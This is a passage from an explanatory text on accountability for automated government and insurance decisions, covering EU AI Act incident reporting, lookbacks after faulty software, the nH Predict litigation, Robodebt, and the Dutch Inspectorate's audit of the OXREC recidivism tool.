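The deployer has its own duties under Article 26(5). It must suspend a system that it has reason to think poses a risk, and notify the provider and the regulator. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. If it can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself under Article 73.

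The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as partly an early warning system that lets regulators spot harmful patterns. A benefits office sees only its own claims, but a regulator could notice the same fault in reports from five offices.

It is less clear which wrong refusals count as serious incidents. A model that refuses immigrants more often because of their origin could well breach fundamental rights obligations. If an office counts a payslip twice and wrongly refuses a claimant, that alone is probably not a serious incident, but it might be one if she then goes without medicine and becomes seriously ill. It might still be one if a caseworker signed the refusal, because the definition includes indirect harm. The office should keep an internal register with a much lower threshold, so that the analyst can look for patterns among errors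 that nobody has to report.

Repairing a system can destroy evidence of why it failed. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The office's contract should also require the vendor to keep a working copy of any faulty version it replaces.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. Like Article 72, it should in practice start when the postponed high-risk rules do, which for the benefits office is December 2027 at the earliest.

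### Finding the people a fault affected

Restoring the old version protects only future claimants. To find people the fault has already harmed, the office needs a lookback, which means finding and re-examining past decisions that the fault may have affected.

Suppose a faulty version ran for 12 working days in the larger office. At 3,000 decisions a day, it affected up to 36,000 decisions, of which 3,600 were refusals. At ten minutes each, re-examining the refusals takes 600 hours. The ten caseworkers have a combined 60 productive hours a day, so they would need ten days of doing nothing else, during which another 30,000 claims would arrive. If the office spared only two caseworkers, the lookback would take 50 working days. The office should bring in extra staff and start with claimants who are close to losing their homes.

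Knowing the cause can greatly reduce the work. If the fault was counting duplicate payslips, software can search the stored files for duplicates. Suppose it finds them in 240 of the refused claims, which take 40 hours to re-examine. The office should also check a random 300 of the other 3,360 refusals, which takes 50 hours, in case the fault had other effects. If none of the 300 shows the fault, the office can be about 95 percent confident that it affected no more than 1 percent of the rest, or about 34 people. Both checks together take 90 hours, compared with 600 for re-examining every refusal.

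The re-examination should be blind, like the second reviews described earlier. It will also find errors that the fault didn't cause. If 15 percent of refusals are normally wrong, the office would expect 540 wrong refusals among the 3,600 even without the fault. If it finds 900, the fault probably caused about 360 of them, but the office owes all 900 claimants a correction. The other 540 also imply that the office was wrongly refusing about 45 people a day before the fault began. A manager who suspects this may prefer a narrow lookback, which is a good reason to have the compliance officer set its scope.

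All of this assumes that the office knows which decisions the faulty version influenced. If it didn't log versions, and the vendor can say only that the update ran for some time between March and May, the office has to review the refusals from all 65 working days. Reviewing these 19,500 refusals would take 3,250 hours, or about 54 days of work for all ten caseworkers, even though fewer than one in five came from the faulty version. If the vendor tried the update on some claims while the old version handled the others, even the exact dates wouldn't identify who was affected.

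The office might then write to all 19,500 people and invite them to request a new decision. This is cheap, but it leaves claimants to get the error corrected, and people who gave up after a wrongful refusal may be the least likely to reply.

### Telling claimants and putting things right

When the file already shows that a refusal was wrong, the office should reverse it and pay without waiting for an application. The letter should explain in plain language what went wrong, how the office reached the new decision and how to challenge it. Any time limit for an appeal should start from this letter, because claimants could not have known about the fault earlier. (English claimants whose decisions had no meaningful human involvement also have the Article 22C rights described earlier.)

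A better explanation in the original letter could have made some of this unnecessary. If the seasonal worker's letter had listed the payslips behind her income figure, with dates and amounts, she could have spotted the duplicate within a minute instead of waiting months for a tribunal to find it.

Back payment may not cover the whole loss. The seasonal worker, for example, may also owe late fees on her rent. The office should pay costs that its error caused and correct any wrong information it gave to other agencies or debt collectors. A payment seven months later can't undo an eviction, so a lookback should start with the most urgent cases. Some people will have moved, and advice centers may be able to reach those who no longer open letters from the office.

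### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

An office can't rely on claimants to find its errors, or treat the share of appeals that succeed as its error rate, because people may appeal only a small share of its decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public insurance program for older Americans, insurers often require approval before they will pay for treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded.

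Only 11.5 percent of denials were appealed, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals covered about 9.3 percent of all denials. The success rate doesn't show that about 80 percent of all denials were wrong, because nobody reviewed the 88.5 percent that were not appealed. Based on these figures alone, the share of all denials that an appeal would overturn could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if none of the unappealed denials would have been overturned, to about 98 percent, if all of them would have been.

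The share of all denials that were wrong could be well below 80 percent because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But the sickest patients may also have strong cases and be unable to appeal. A reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was wrong, since the doctor may have sent new documents with the appeal. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives a lower appeal success rate of 67 percent. Insurers may have become more accurate, but a change in who appeals could also lower the rate.

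Estimating the error rate requires re-examining a random sample of decisions, but successful appeals can still show what kinds of error occur. For example, five reversals that all involve duplicate payslips should prompt an investigation, whatever share of claimants appealed.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A widely quoted "90 percent error rate" comes from this kind of reasoning. It concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care patients will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. Patients and the estates of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care, and that staff had to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length or face discipline. Such a rule, if it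 existed, would have left reviewers with little power to depart from the prediction.

The complaint asserts that nH Predict has a known error rate of 90 percent and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. The first figure rests on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed on appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) points out that this covers only the denials people challenged. The 0.2 percent comes from a study of a different market, the insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Even if both figures were right for nH Predict, they would show that only 0.18 percent of all denials were reversed.

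In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denies the allegations about reversal rates. A company spokesperson told Becker's that the nH Predict tool helps inform families and care providers about a patient's needs and does not decide coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

No court has decided who is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims continue. These depend on insurance documents in which UnitedHealth told customers that clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions. Customers may therefore try to enforce a company's description of human review as a promise.

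The patients would normally have had to complete a four-level appeals process before suing. The court waived this requirement because of two further allegations, which it had to treat as true at that stage. One was that UnitedHealth issued a new denial soon after a patient won an appeal. The other was that it paid the few claims that got close to the final level, which ended those appeals before a court could review them. If these allegations are true, the appeals record is even weaker evidence of the error rate.

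*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict tool works and what it was for, the incentives of staff who recommend care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code or data. The order also cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That supports the patients' case, but a rise in denials doesn't show how many were wrong or whether the tool caused them. The judge expressly postponed deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage.

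As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the patients sue on behalf of others. The May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, however, the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so the timetable may have changed.

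### Robodebt

The Australian government kept its faulty Robodebt scheme running for three years after the problems became public. The scheme looked for benefit overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used simple automated arithmetic, not machine learning. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which Catherine Holmes led from 2022, the scheme began in 2015 as a Department of Human Services proposal to save money.

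Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data generally gave totals for longer periods. According to the commission's account, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the system divided a total evenly across the fortnights under review. If the average was above what a person could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment.

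Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports that she has no earnings while on the benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented but typical rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$425 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that produces a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

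This was common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* presents Peter Whiteford's analysis of official data, which he did for the commission. Three-quarters of the people affected had received unemployment or youth benefits, and only 20 to 40 percent of people on those benefits had earnings at the same time. For most of the others, any wages in the tax data must have come from a different part of the year.

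Before Robodebt, department staff investigated these mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department stopped doing most of this work and told recipients to explain the mismatch, often online. Someone who didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, could receive a debt based on the average. The department took repayments out of current benefits, made former recipients agree to repayment plans, and used debt collectors.

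In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that using averages in this way was inconsistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law. By the end of 2016, there was heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government continued the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme also survived several oversight inquiries and many tribunal decisions against averaging. Those decisions were unpublished and the department generally didn't appeal them, so it could correct individual debts while using the same method on everyone else. Even one tribunal decision that averaging did not prove a debt should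 have led to a lookback at other debts calculated that way.

In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages. Later that month, it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was unlawful. By then, the scheme had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The commission heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

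In May 2020, the government promised to refund the money. A class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to resolve a challenge to that settlement.

The commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's recommendations included a legal framework for automated government decisions, with plain-language explanations for the people affected, a clear route to review, and access for independent experts to examine the algorithms. The commission also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit such decisions. In November 2023, the government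 accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

In 2024, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. Reforms that year included a new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October. The law that created it also restored an advisory council to look for wider problems in how agencies make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department did not begin consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions until November 2024.

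## Carrying out an independent audit

An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by people who neither run the workflow nor report to those who do. The Robodebt commission wanted an outside body with the power to audit automated decisions. In 2025, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security audited the country's probation service in this way. It concentrated on OXREC, the faulty tool for predicting reoffending that probation officers had used since 2018, and published the results in February 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

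### How OXREC works

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool estimates how likely a person is to offend again within one year and within two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it in 2016 from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex, violent offenses, drug misuse, income and a score for the person's neighborhood. The software adds up the weights assigned to the answers and uses a formula to convert the total into a percentage. For reoffending of any kind, less than 30 percent counts as low risk, 30 to 50 percent as medium, and above 50 percent as high.

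Probation officers have to fill in OXREC when they advise a prosecutor or court about a suspect or offender. For example, they might recommend treatment or a ban from certain places.

Before the launch, the service asked the developers to test the tool on data from 2011 and 2012 about 15,401 Dutch people. The developers paired people who had reoffended with people who hadn't, and the reoffender had the higher score in 68 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent in Sweden and the 50 percent expected from guessing. The tool also greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending, so the developers multiplied everyone's result by the same factor.

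That kind of correction fixes only the average. Suppose a tool predicts a 40 percent risk of reoffending for two equally large groups, but 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other reoffend. Multiplying every prediction by three-quarters lowers it to 30 percent, which is correct on average but ten points too high for the first group and ten points too low for the second.

### Audits of models, workflows and governance

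People use the word "audit" for examinations that differ a great deal in what they can find.

| What the auditor examines | Main question | What it could find about OXREC | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does it predict well, and equally well for different groups? | Weaker predictions in the Netherlands than in Sweden | Errors in the copy that staff actually use |
| The workflow | Do the software and the staff together reach sound decisions? | Wrong formulas in the software, and training that discourages disagreement | Whether anyone would notice the next fault |
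| The organization's governance | Who is responsible for the tool, and do they act on problems? | No single owner and no regular retesting | A coding error in an organization with good paperwork |

The developers' test before launch was a model audit, but it was not independent. The bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring tools also mainly examine a model's results. The Inspectorate instead examined the workflow and its governance. It reviewed the published studies of OXREC but did not compare the tool's predictions with recent reoffending, so its audit can't show how well a correctly programmed OXREC would work today.

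### Fixing the question and the criteria

The Inspectorate asked whether the probation service used algorithms responsibly. It divided this into four questions: which algorithms the service used, whether they met the standards for government algorithms, how they could affect vulnerable people, and how well the service had prepared for the AI Act. It judged the tools on human control, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and governance, using a framework it had published in January 2025.

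An auditor has to choose between a broad question like this and a narrow one. A broad question makes sense for a first audit because nobody knows yet where the problems are. If the Inspectorate had asked only about discrimination, it would probably never have looked at the code. But a broad audit is less thorough on each topic, since the same few people have to cover law, software and staff behavior within a few months.

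Audits often fail at this stage by adopting criteria that an organization can meet by producing a document. The probation service would have passed if the criterion had been a policy letting staff depart from the score, because its training material told them they could. It is much harder to test whether staff depart from the score when it is wrong. Publishing the criteria in advance also helps, because neither side can then adjust the standard after seeing the results.

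### Mapping the workflow

Next, the auditor follows a decision from beginning to end. The service gave the Inspectorate a list of seven algorithms. The Inspectorate chose four for closer study because staff used them to assess risk: OXREC and three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. It set aside the other three, including software that matches people with community service placements.

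To use OXREC, the officer gathers information about matters such as work, housing and attitude, then enters the 13 answers. The software calculates the risk, copies the percentage and category into the advice, and prompts the officer for a final judgment. The advice goes to a prosecutor or judge. The Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned OXREC's assessment. Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings online, so the true number is probably higher.

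An auditor has to choose how far to follow a decision. Auditing only the probation service does not show what judges do with the score, but following the decision into the courts requires the cooperation of several more organizations. The Inspectorate mostly stayed within the probation service.

A common mistake is to rely on the organization's own list of tools, which leaves out anything that managers have forgotten or call by another name. The probation service did not consider OXREC to be AI, so a request for its "AI systems" might have missed it. The Inspectorate asked about algorithms instead. Auditors can also check the list against purchasing records and ask staff which spreadsheets they use.

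### Securing access

The Inspectorate was able to carry out the audit because it obtained the source code, its change history, the functional design, the training material and usage figures. The developers had published the correct formulas in a scientific journal, so an auditor who read only that description would have found nothing wrong. The Inspectorate also used the change history to date the faults to the launch in 2018.

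Auditors have to decide whether documents are enough or they need access to the running system. Many settle for a vendor-prepared demonstration or summary. It is better to agree on access in writing before the work starts, including the right to run test cases and publish the results. If the organization later refuses access to part of the system, the auditor should say so openly and give no opinion on that part.

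### Testing the software

The Inspectorate compared the service's code with the published formulas and found three faults.

- OXREC has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else, and the software had swapped them. It overestimated the risk for people who were not detained and underestimated it for those who were.
- The software treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained.
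- The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this type of model, a weight *w* multiplies the rate of reoffending by *e*ʷ, so a drug problem raised the rate by 67 percent when it should have raised it by 77 percent.

The swapped formulas and the six-month error canceled out for people detained for short periods. The software wrongly classed them as not detained, but because of the swap it then applied the formula for detainees, which was the correct one. Repairing only the swap would therefore have made their scores too low. The service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the audit. The response mentions several adjustments but does not specify whether they included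 a fix for the six-month error. The service has promised to check all the code before it uses OXREC again.

Auditors can test the published model, the vendor's copy or the software that staff use. They often make the mistake of not testing the software that staff use, which explains how OXREC could pass a scientific validation and still give wrong results for seven years. Somebody could have found the swap in 2018 by calculating the risk for one detained and one non-detained person by hand.

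To estimate the effect of the faults, the Inspectorate simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. The results for the risk category were as follows.

| Category in the service's software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
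| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For reoffending of any kind, the software put about 21 percent of combinations in the wrong category, usually one that was too low. The percentage it showed was wrong for every combination. It was too low in 75 percent of them, by an average of 4.9 points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Many of these errors did not change the category. A person shown at 35 percent instead of 40 was at medium risk either way, but a person shown at 47 percent instead of 52 was rated medium risk instead of high.

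The 21 percent is a share of possible combinations, and the share of real people could be quite different because a simulation like this gives a very unusual set of answers the same weight as a common one. For example, if a fault changes the category for one of two profiles, counting each profile once gives an error rate of 50 percent. If nine out of ten real people have the other profile, the true rate is 10 percent. The swap also made scores too high for people who were not detained, so if they made up most of the caseload, scores that were too high may have been more common than in the simulation.

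The figure also covers more than the three coding faults. The original OXREC used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and the Dutch version omitted both. The service left out migration background because using it would have violated the constitution's ban on discrimination. Instead, the software gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as not having it, and officers could not correct this.

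The Inspectorate counted both omissions as faults because they lead to errors for individuals. That is fair for severe mental illness, since the tool underestimated the risk for people with such an illness. But the simulation compared the service's scores with scores that included migration background, which the service could not lawfully have used. Part of the 21 percent may therefore come from leaving out migration background, which was right in principle, even if retraining the model without the variable would have been a better way to do it.

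A more informative test would recalculate real people's scores from their stored answers, which the service has collected since 2018. This would show how many people the three coding faults moved to another category, although it could not correct for a mental illness that nobody had entered.

### Analyzing decisions

In 2023 and 2024, officers used OXREC about 43,500 times a year, and their final judgment matched its risk category in 78 percent of cases. For the three sexual offense tools, the figure was 82.1 percent. Auditors often make the mistake of stopping there, but an agreement rate proves little by itself, as explained earlier. The Inspectorate recognized this and did not claim that the score had determined the judgments. It also cited a 2021 university study, which found that the OXREC score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on officers' judgments of general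 reoffending, and that the score had the most influence on their judgments of violent reoffending.

An auditor can work with totals, which takes little effort, or re-examine a sample of decisions, which is slow but shows whether they were right. The Inspectorate worked with totals. Officers agreed with the score 78 percent of the time, so they departed from it about 9,600 times a year, and they had to give reasons each time. Experienced officers could review a few hundred of those cases blind, along with the same number of cases in which the original officer agreed with the score.

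The audit did not examine how OXREC affected officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. It therefore does not show that any particular person received a wrong sentence, or that 21 percent of advice was wrong. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), the government said there were no known cases of people wrongly receiving a harsher punishment because of an algorithm. This is weak reassurance, because nobody had traced the scores to sentences.

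The overall effect of the faults on officers' advice may be measurable, even though their effect in a single case is not. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid argues that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed any advice, because an officer's judgment cannot be reconstructed. However, an audit could compare people whose scores are nearly the same but whose labels differ. The software labels a person with a score of 49 percent medium risk and a person with 51 percent high risk. If officers judged 40 percent of the people just below the line to be high risk and 60 percent of those just above it, the label probably influenced them. The service could also recalculate scores to find people whose category was wrong and whose officer had agreed with it, and could sensibly start a lookback with those cases.

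### Interviewing staff

The Inspectorate interviewed five probation officers. Some said that OXREC counted as much as their own assessment, reduced how much they had to think and explain, and could decide a doubtful case. Others thought they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews can show that a problem exists, but are too few to show how common it is.

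The training material supported the more worrying accounts. A podcast for staff likened an officer's judgment without OXREC to tossing a coin. It also said that when the tool rated someone low risk and the officer thought medium, she could check whether the score was perhaps one or two points away from the medium category and adjust her own judgment accordingly. Officers could not see the weights, so they didn't know which answers had produced a high score. Nobody had taught them enough about how the tool worked to recognize when it was less reliable.

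The screen made this worse by showing officers the score immediately before the software asked for their final judgment, which risks anchoring their judgment to it. The service describes OXREC as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgment and insists it is not decisive. For it to work as a mirror, officers would have to record their own view before the score appears, as the benefits office's caseworkers do. The Inspectorate could then have counted how often the score changed their minds.

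Many auditors speak mainly to managers, or to staff whom managers have selected. The Inspectorate also spoke to directors, privacy officers, programmers and trainers. Comparing their answers with the podcast and the screen was probably more useful than doing more interviews would have been, because official policy described the tool only as support.

### Examining governance

The three organizations that make up the probation service had not made any one person or body responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered, and advice on maintaining them came case by case. Nobody regularly retested OXREC on recent data, and the service had too few software tests to find the faults.

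The service also lacked a data protection impact assessment for the four tools, although the GDPR requires one for this kind of profiling. It had assessed the advisory process as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms. An auditor who only checked whether an assessment existed would have missed the gap. Checking that documents exist without reading them is probably the most common failure in governance audits.

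Alternatively, an auditor can choose one past warning and trace what the organization did about it. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued in a Dutch law journal that the neighborhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighborhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity. The responsible minister told parliament that the score reflected socioeconomic status. Neither explained why the score could not also stand in for ethnicity, and over the next five years the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination.

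The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both the neighborhood score and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An organization may use them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The service had said that the neighborhood score changed results by only 0 to 2 percent on average, which makes a substantial improvement hard to prove. The Inspectorate concluded that using the two variables in this way was prohibited.

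The government has not gone that far. It told parliament that the service would investigate the variables and remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and it accepted that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make the estimates less realistic. The service could test this by comparing how well OXREC predicts with and without the two variables. Even if they improved its predictions, the service would have to show that the benefit outweighed the harm.

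### Reporting the findings

The Inspectorate concluded that the service did not use OXREC responsibly. It found no faults in the software of the three sexual offense tools, but the service could not show that it used them responsibly, partly because nobody appeared to have tested two of them on Dutch offenders.

An auditor has to decide how firmly to state a result and how to summarize it for people who will read only one sentence. Qualifications tend to get lost as people repeat a result. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the press release about the audit, the probation service had wrongly assessed the risk in approximately a quarter of its recommendations. This rounded up 21 percent and treated possible combinations of answers as real recommendations. A member of parliament then repeated "about a quarter" in Tweede Kamer's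 *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026). The government's answer gave the correct percentage but called it a share of cases and attributed all of it to the software faults. A good summary would have been that the faults and omissions changed the risk category for 21 percent of possible combinations of answers, and that nobody knows the figure for real people.

The audited organization should be able to correct mistakes before publication. The Inspectorate let the service do this and published the service's comments. One of their disagreements was about whether OXREC counts as AI.

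### The dispute over whether OXREC is AI

The service argued that OXREC is not an AI system because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that under the AI Act a system "may" adapt after launch but does not have to, and that the test is whether it infers how to produce its output. The developers had used Cox regression, a standard statistical method, to learn the weights from data on prisoners whose later offenses they knew. In the Inspectorate's view, this is machine learning, so OXREC is a high-risk AI system, and the main duties that apply to it start in August 2030 because it was already in use.

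Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree that continuous learning is not required, but are less certain about the rest. With Cox regression, researchers choose the variables and how they combine in advance, and the method only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn by itself that, say, young people with many convictions form a separate group. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that simple methods can count too, but they are not binding, and a court could interpret the Act more narrowly.

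Bijlsma and colleagues also doubt the Inspectorate's distinction between OXREC and the three sexual offense tools. The Inspectorate did not consider those three tools AI because people had devised their scoring rules. But those rules also rest on statistical research, and the exception for rules written by people seems intended for simpler software, such as a program that sorts customer records. A broad definition of AI could extend the Act to everyday statistical tools in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exclude software that affects whether someone goes to prison. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

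The audit's main findings hold whether or not the tool is AI, since swapped formulas are a fault either way. But the dispute makes the role of staff more important. The Act bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling. The Inspectorate considered OXREC lawful under this rule because an officer makes the final assessment. That defense weakens as officers defer more to the score.

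### Following up

In July 2025, the Inspectorate warned the directors of the three organizations about its first findings. The service began repairing the software, preparing the missing privacy assessments and setting up a program to improve governance. It kept using OXREC until February 12, 2026, the day the audit became public. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 more times in those seven months, some of them after the swap was fixed.

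The government told parliament that suspending the tool earlier would have been irresponsible, because many officers needed new working arrangements. That may be true, but it suggests that the service had no plan for working without a tool that all its advice relied on. A short warning to officers and courts that the scores were unreliable would have taken much less preparation.

During the suspension, officers assess the risk without OXREC, with safeguards such as a second officer or a review by colleagues. The podcast probably understated the officers' ability when it compared their own judgment to a coin toss. If that comparison were accurate, the courts would now be receiving very poor advice.

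In *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note it released, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid confirms that it aims to bring OXREC back after the improvements because it believes OXREC makes advice more efficient and consistent. During the suspension, the service could test that belief by running a corrected OXREC in silent mode and later comparing both the scores and the officers' judgments with actual reoffending.

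The service accepted all five recommendations. They cover governance, regular retesting and retraining, software checks, compliance with the law, and a progress report every six months. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

In a follow-up, the auditor can either retest the work or accept a written statement that it is done. Many auditors accept the statement and close the finding, but this would be a mistake for OXREC because repairing one fault could expose another. Someone other than the programmer who made the repairs should recalculate the scores.

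### Independence, competence and pay

The Inspectorate does not run the probation service or report to it, so it was independent in the sense used here. But it belongs to the Ministry of Justice and Security, which is politically responsible for the service. The service also asked the ministry for money to make the improvements. The Netherlands Court of Audit is further removed from the service because it is outside the ministries.

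This connection does not seem to have softened the findings. But the Inspectorate was cautious about suspension. It said suspending OXREC would be "logical" if the service could not repair it quickly, but left this out of its five numbered recommendations. It explained that it had not studied the consequences of suspension and that the service expected them to be very harmful. This may have been ordinary prudence, but an auditor with no ties to the ministry would have been easier to believe.

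An audit like this also needs several kinds of expertise. A programmer can find a wrong weight in the code but may not know that a score shown at the wrong moment can influence an officer. For its first audit of algorithms, the Inspectorate consulted the data protection authority, the human rights institute and Van Dijck. Its list of outside interviews does not include the tool's developers, who could have explained why they handled the two omitted variables as they did.

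The Inspectorate's budget did not depend on pleasing the probation service. A private auditor whom the audited organization chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a harsh report may lose the auditor the next contract. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in pollution audits. Industrial plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors passed far fewer plants that exceeded the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

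The experiment changed several things, so it doesn't show how much the source of the pay mattered alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a decision workflow. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to have a regulator or another outside body choose the auditor, and to fix the fee before anyone knows the result. An organization's internal audit department can carry out checks more often and usually gets access more easily, but its staff depend on the employer they are auditing.

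### How audits can give false assurance

The accounting scholar Michael Power warned in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual that makes people feel secure without examining what matters. Organizations then learn to produce whatever is easy to audit. On this view, a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives managers an answer to critics and discourages others from investigating.

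OXREC's history partly supports this. The service chose the tool partly because researchers had developed it scientifically and tested it on Dutch data. They published the results, including the weaker ones. But they had tested the published model on people from 2011 and 2012, and the service later used different software on different people. The service also changed the meaning of some questions. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. Eleven of the 13 definitions differed in some way.

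The new audit could be misread in the same way, as evidence that the tools work. The Inspectorate found no coding faults in the three sexual offense tools, and the government saw no need to suspend them. But the Inspectorate established only that the software adds up the points correctly. Whether those points predict reoffending among Dutch offenders today remains largely untested.

This is more a reason to give audits a clear scope than a reason not to audit. The formulas had been the wrong way round for seven years, and nobody had noticed until the Inspectorate read the code.

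### What would justify a clean opinion

In a clean opinion, an auditor states that an examination found no important failure to meet the criteria. Failing to find a fault is not enough to support this unless the auditor ran tests that would probably have found one. If OXREC returns, an auditor should want at least the following evidence:

- Separately written software recalculates every score from the past year and gets the same results. Once the program exists, checking 43,500 scores costs little more than checking 50.
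- Among people assessed at least two years ago, actual reoffending is close to the predicted rate, both overall and for groups such as people who were not detained.
- Officers record their own judgment first, and tests with seeded cases show how often they correct a wrong score.
- The tool has one owner, who can show at least one problem that monitoring found and describe how the service fixed it. A file with no problems in several years more likely means that nobody looked.
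- The service has tested whether advice is better with the score than without it.

The second item is harder than it looks because good advice can prevent reoffending and so make a correct prediction seem wrong, as with the calls to claimants described earlier. The auditor therefore has to consider what happened to people after the advice.

Small groups are also harder to test. If OXREC correctly predicts a 40 percent risk for 400 people, the actual rate will usually fall within about five points of that. With 50 people, the range is about 14 points either way, so a serious error could go unnoticed. The auditor should name the groups that were too small to test and leave them out of the audit opinion.

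The opinion should also specify the software version, period and kinds of people it covers, and it should lapse when any of these changes significantly. A judge learns very little from reading that OXREC has passed an audit. It would be more useful to read that the current version calculates scores correctly and predicts within five points for men who were not detained, but that nobody has tested it on people with a severe mental illness.

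## Governance structures inside organizations

A clean audit opinion no longer applies once the software changes, and the next audit may be a year away. Until then, someone inside the organization has to notice faults and have the authority to stop the system. Banks, hospitals and US government agencies have given that authority to different people, who differ in what evidence they see and how much they risk by stopping the system.

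### The three lines in a bank

A bank that lends with a scoring model usually divides responsibility into three lines. The first line is the lending department, which owns the model and answers for the results. The second is a risk department, whose validators test the model and can refuse to approve it or limit its use. They report to a chief risk officer, whose targets should not depend on how much the bank lends. Internal audit is the third line. It doesn't retest the model but checks whether the validators did their job, and it reports to the board's audit committee. (The executive owner, compliance officer and internal auditors in the benefits office's responsibility table have similar roles.)

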